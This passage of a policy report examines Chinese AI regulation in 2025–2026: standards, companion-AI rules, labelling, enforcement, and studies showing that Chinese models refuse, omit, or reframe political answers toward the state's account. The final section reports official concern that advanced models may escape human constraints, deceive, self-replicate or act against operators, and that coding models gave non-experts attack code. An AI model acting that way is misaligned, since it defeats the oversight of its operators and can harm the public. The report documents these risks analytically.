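- **Fast** means that regulators issue rules soon after a problem appears and reuse what they have already built, such as the algorithm registry.
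- **Flexible** means that a regulation leaves the details to technical standards such as TC260's.

Officials also learned from the process. When the CAC began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, Sheehan writes, it had only a crude understanding of the technology. Years of meetings and test results have since made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". So Beijing can make compliance easier without lifting any political restrictions. It can also tighten a standard just as quickly, because it need not rewrite the regulation first.

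Sheehan thinks policy matters much less than money, researchers and computing power, and he notes that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. He does not claim that regulation caused China's success, and he acknowledges that the rules slowed the first Chinese chatbots.

The catch-up shows that the rules did not cripple the industry, but not how much they harmed it. Nobody knows how quickly Chinese companies would have advanced without them, and focusing on DeepSeek makes it easy to overlook the firms that gave up on generative AI. DeepSeek could also train R1 without registering it, so its technical success is weak evidence about the effect of rules that apply once a chatbot opens to the public. And Chinese companies caught up under the softened rules of July 2023, but might have done worse under the April draft.

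Still, the leading companies have already done much of the work needed to comply. DeepSeek and Alibaba have built their filters and test questions and now mainly need to maintain them, so looser political tests might help a new competitor more than either company. Shortages of money and advanced chips hold the leading companies back more than the tests do, and Beijing can try to ease both shortages without changing what a chatbot may say about the Party.

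## What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Chinese regulators dropped impractical requirements from several draft rules and approved far more chatbots than before. They also issued more rules, and there is no sign in the available tests of Chinese models that the limits on political content have loosened.

### Drafts and final rules

On 25 April 2025, two months after Xi's symposium, China's standards authority published the final version of the standard that chatbots must meet for registration, along with two related standards on training data and annotation. Annotations are examples that people write or rate for fine-tuning a model, and security annotations teach the model to avoid the listed risks. AI Safety in China reported that the final version cut the required share of security annotations from 30 percent of all annotations in the draft to 3 percent.

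The authority also added a minimum of 200 examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in all if each example covers one risk. For a company with fewer than about 207,000 annotations, that minimum is now the stricter requirement. The final texts kept the 31 risks, but they also require companies to test multilingual chatbots in several languages and hold models that run on users' devices to equivalent moderation standards. Companies have less preparation to do, but their chatbots must still avoid the same content as before.

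The CAC and four other agencies made larger concessions in their April 2026 regulation on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the regulation with the December 2025 draft.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "human-like" AI | Only services offering continuous emotional interaction; tutoring bots and office assistants exempt |
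| User at risk of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | Provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Settings for minors | One minor mode | Several modes for different ages |
| Users under 14 | No specific consent rule | Parents must consent |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Banned |

The agencies eased the duties that would have cost companies most, such as keeping staff ready to take over conversations, and tightened those that protect children. The regulation took effect on 15 July 2026.

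At least one final text was stricter than its draft. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", and the final version dropped that phrase. These reviews can cover research that never leads to a public service, even though the Interim Measures exempt such research.

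Labelling rules also added duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Downloaded files must still carry the visible label. Content platforms must check the metadata and add a warning to anything they suspect is AI-generated, according to the law firm CMS. Earlier regulations called for labels, but Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* notes that a mandatory technical standard accompanies the new rules.

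Beijing's internet regulator reported in September 2026 that 68 large companies in the city used both kinds of AI label, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The regulator also counted 597 billion items labelled when they were generated.

Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it only commits the state to supporting AI research and improving oversight. AI Safety in China found that the article imposes no new duties on companies.

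Regulators increased the total number of duties on companies, though they listened to companies about how to write the new rules, as they had in 2023. The final companion rule is easier to follow than its draft, but companies had no such rule before July 2026. The labelling standard and the ethics committees were also new requirements. Comparing final rules with their drafts can therefore make regulators look more lenient than they are.

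### Registrations

The CAC registered 446 generative AI services in 2025, up from 238 in 2024 and 64 in the last months of 2023. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 registrations since April 2024, but that total almost certainly includes 2023, because it equals the sum of the three figures.

The three figures all appear to count services that completed the national procedure. Local offices separately count applications that only call an already registered model. They listed 435 of these in all, 330 in 2025 and 105 earlier. Adding these local listings to the national figure for 2025 but not to those for earlier years would greatly exaggerate the growth.

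The 2025 standard left the pass marks unchanged, so lower pass marks cannot explain the increase. It could have come from easier official tests, better filters or more applicants, and the published figures do not separate these causes. Free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had probably brought in more applicants, though.

The local procedure is better evidence of lighter treatment, because it spares many small products the full national review. But officials had already used it for about 100 applications before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek's success did not prompt it.

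### Campaigns and penalties

From April to July 2025, just after Xi courted the technology companies, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the CAC's public report on the results. According to the report, the model maker Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and companies including 360 had improved their filters for "politically sensitive and pornographic content". At least in Beijing, where these results come from, the regulator was still asking for stronger political filters.

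A second campaign, in 2026, targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to minors. By 2 September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The first offenders listed in the CAC's notice, reprinted by National Business Daily, are accounts that used AI to remake classics such as *Journey to the West* as lurid videos.

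These totals are of little use for judging how the CAC treats DeepSeek or Alibaba. Most of the examples are social media accounts that posted AI-generated material, and removing their posts does not hurt model makers. The absence of political cases is also weak evidence, since chatbots are supposed to block forbidden answers before anyone can post them.

The CAC pressed ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to inspect their leading chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, respectively) and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). It announced no penalties for them. In Zhejiang, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, the regulator advised important platforms individually on how to comply.

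The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began penalising companies for missing labels in November 2025, within three months of the labelling rules taking effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*). It published another batch of cases in February 2026. In April 2026 it flagged labelling failures in three products from ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies. They were the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the companion app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng (Jiang 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

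| Date | Offender | Violation | Announced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Various mobile apps | Missing labels | Warnings, correction orders, removal from app stores |
| April 2026 | Three ByteDance products | Ineffective labels | Summons, correction orders, warnings, penalties for responsible staff |
| September 2026 | Sichuan company's chatbot inside WeChat | Missing labels, no security assessment | Taken offline |
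| September 2026 | Jiangsu company's two websites that relay other companies' models | No security assessment | Correction order, warning, action against responsible staff |

The CAC does punish large companies, but it punished ByteDance mildly. It announced no fine or suspension and, according to Reuters, gave no details of the penalties for staff. The newsletter Trivium China described the action as naming and shaming. Public criticism from the CAC can still worry a company that needs its approval for each new product.

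Four cases are too few to show that the CAC favors national champions. The Sichuan company lost its service, which might suggest that small firms fare worse, but *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) explains that it had also skipped the security assessment, a more serious failing. The Jiangsu company had skipped the assessment too, yet received only a warning. The CAC's September notice could also explain mild penalties. It reserves fines, removal and closure for offenders who refuse to correct their mistakes, and a large company with a compliance department will rarely refuse.

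### What the models say about politics

Researchers have tested Chinese models on political questions several times since 2023, but most of the studies capture a single moment.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

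The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove it. They tested DeepSeek in 2025 and the other Chinese models in 2023. DeepSeek refused more often than two of the three older models, but the models come from different companies, so the comparison cannot show whether the limits changed.

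Counting refusals also misses much of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics in February and March 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. DeepSeek's system blocked only 12 topics outright, but R1's answers left out a good deal of information that appeared in its reasoning.

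*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.7 percent of prompts in Chinese and 2.5 percent in English, mostly on topics such as the persecution of intellectuals. Three months is too short a period to show a change in policy since R1.

The best evidence on change comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They gave the same tests, in Chinese and English, to four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can interpret images. The tests covered subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests, with 2,412 trials per model. Two American AI models judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the government's account, for instance by calling a detention camp a vocational training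 center.

| Qwen model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Alibaba had released the first two models by the end of January 2025 and released the other two later. The newer models refused less often, but they gave the government's version more often and endorsed it more openly. Counting only refusals would therefore make them look freer than the older ones. The chatbot standard may encourage answers that repeat the official line, since it counts them neither as forbidden content nor as refusals.

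The comparison is imperfect because the newer models are somewhat larger, the last has a different architecture, and their answers are about four times as long as the first model's, which leaves more room for official phrases. Human experts often disagreed about which answers promoted the official account. The AI judges missed more than half of the answers that a majority of experts said did so, so the true rates are probably higher. Yang and colleagues also ran downloadable models without the filters that companies add to their public chatbots.

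Alibaba's later models departed from the official account less often than its earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if Beijing had loosened its limits on political content after DeepSeek's success. The evidence doesn't show that regulators ordered a change. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of successive DeepSeek models.

### The AI Law

The State Council, China's cabinet, said in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans that it was preparing a draft AI Law for the legislature. Its May 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, who led one group of scholars that drafted a model law, denied that the effort had stalled. She argued that China would first adapt existing laws and pass small, targeted rules, then write a comprehensive law.

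Legal scholars disagreed about whether China should wait to pass a comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led another drafting group, called in late 2025 for one as soon as possible. According to AI Safety in China, he considered the existing rules fragmented and poorly coordinated but acknowledged that Chinese jurists had not reached a consensus. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page law of general principles, less than half as long as the two earlier drafts. Two articles in state media that month argued that "conditions are not ripe" for a single national law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

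Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with Zhou and Zhang Linghan. The article called for simpler and more consistent rules, possibly through an AI Law, and for "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced open models. A law could reduce overlapping duties for these companies.

Official interest in an AI law revived in 2026. The justice minister promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. On 31 July, IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) said in its headline that the NDRC would accelerate the AI Law, although the remarks it quoted were about monitoring risks and keeping people in charge of AI. The NDRC was more explicit on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's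 *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China still had no national AI law then.

These promises could support either view. With the NDRC involved, the law might simplify the rules for companies, but the agency also promised new safety standards. Without an official draft, nobody can tell whether the law would be more permissive than the Interim Measures.

### Fear of losing control

Some Chinese officials and scholars now worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. This gives Beijing a reason to regulate that has little to do with censorship. A model that never mentions Tiananmen could still help someone attack a power grid or act against its operators' instructions, and keyword lists and political test questions would not reveal either danger.

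The concern was a low priority at first. An early preparatory document for the chatbot standard mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create weapons, but the drafters removed the reference and did not restore it in April 2025. That November, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, gave loss of control "medium-low priority". It considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

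The same think tank was more worried about hacking. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, companies that are national champions because of such models. It rated two of the models as high risk and nine as medium risk. In one test, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

In April 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents. AI Safety in China lists the report's 11 threats, mostly practical ones such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, and its eight proposed standards. TC260 also suggested limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene.

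That November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

So far these worries have led mainly to reports, proposed standards and guidelines for emergencies. Zhou Hui wants to go further and give the State Council a "safety valve", the legal power to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. The State Council could then stop a company while it was still training a model, a stage the Interim Measures do not cover.
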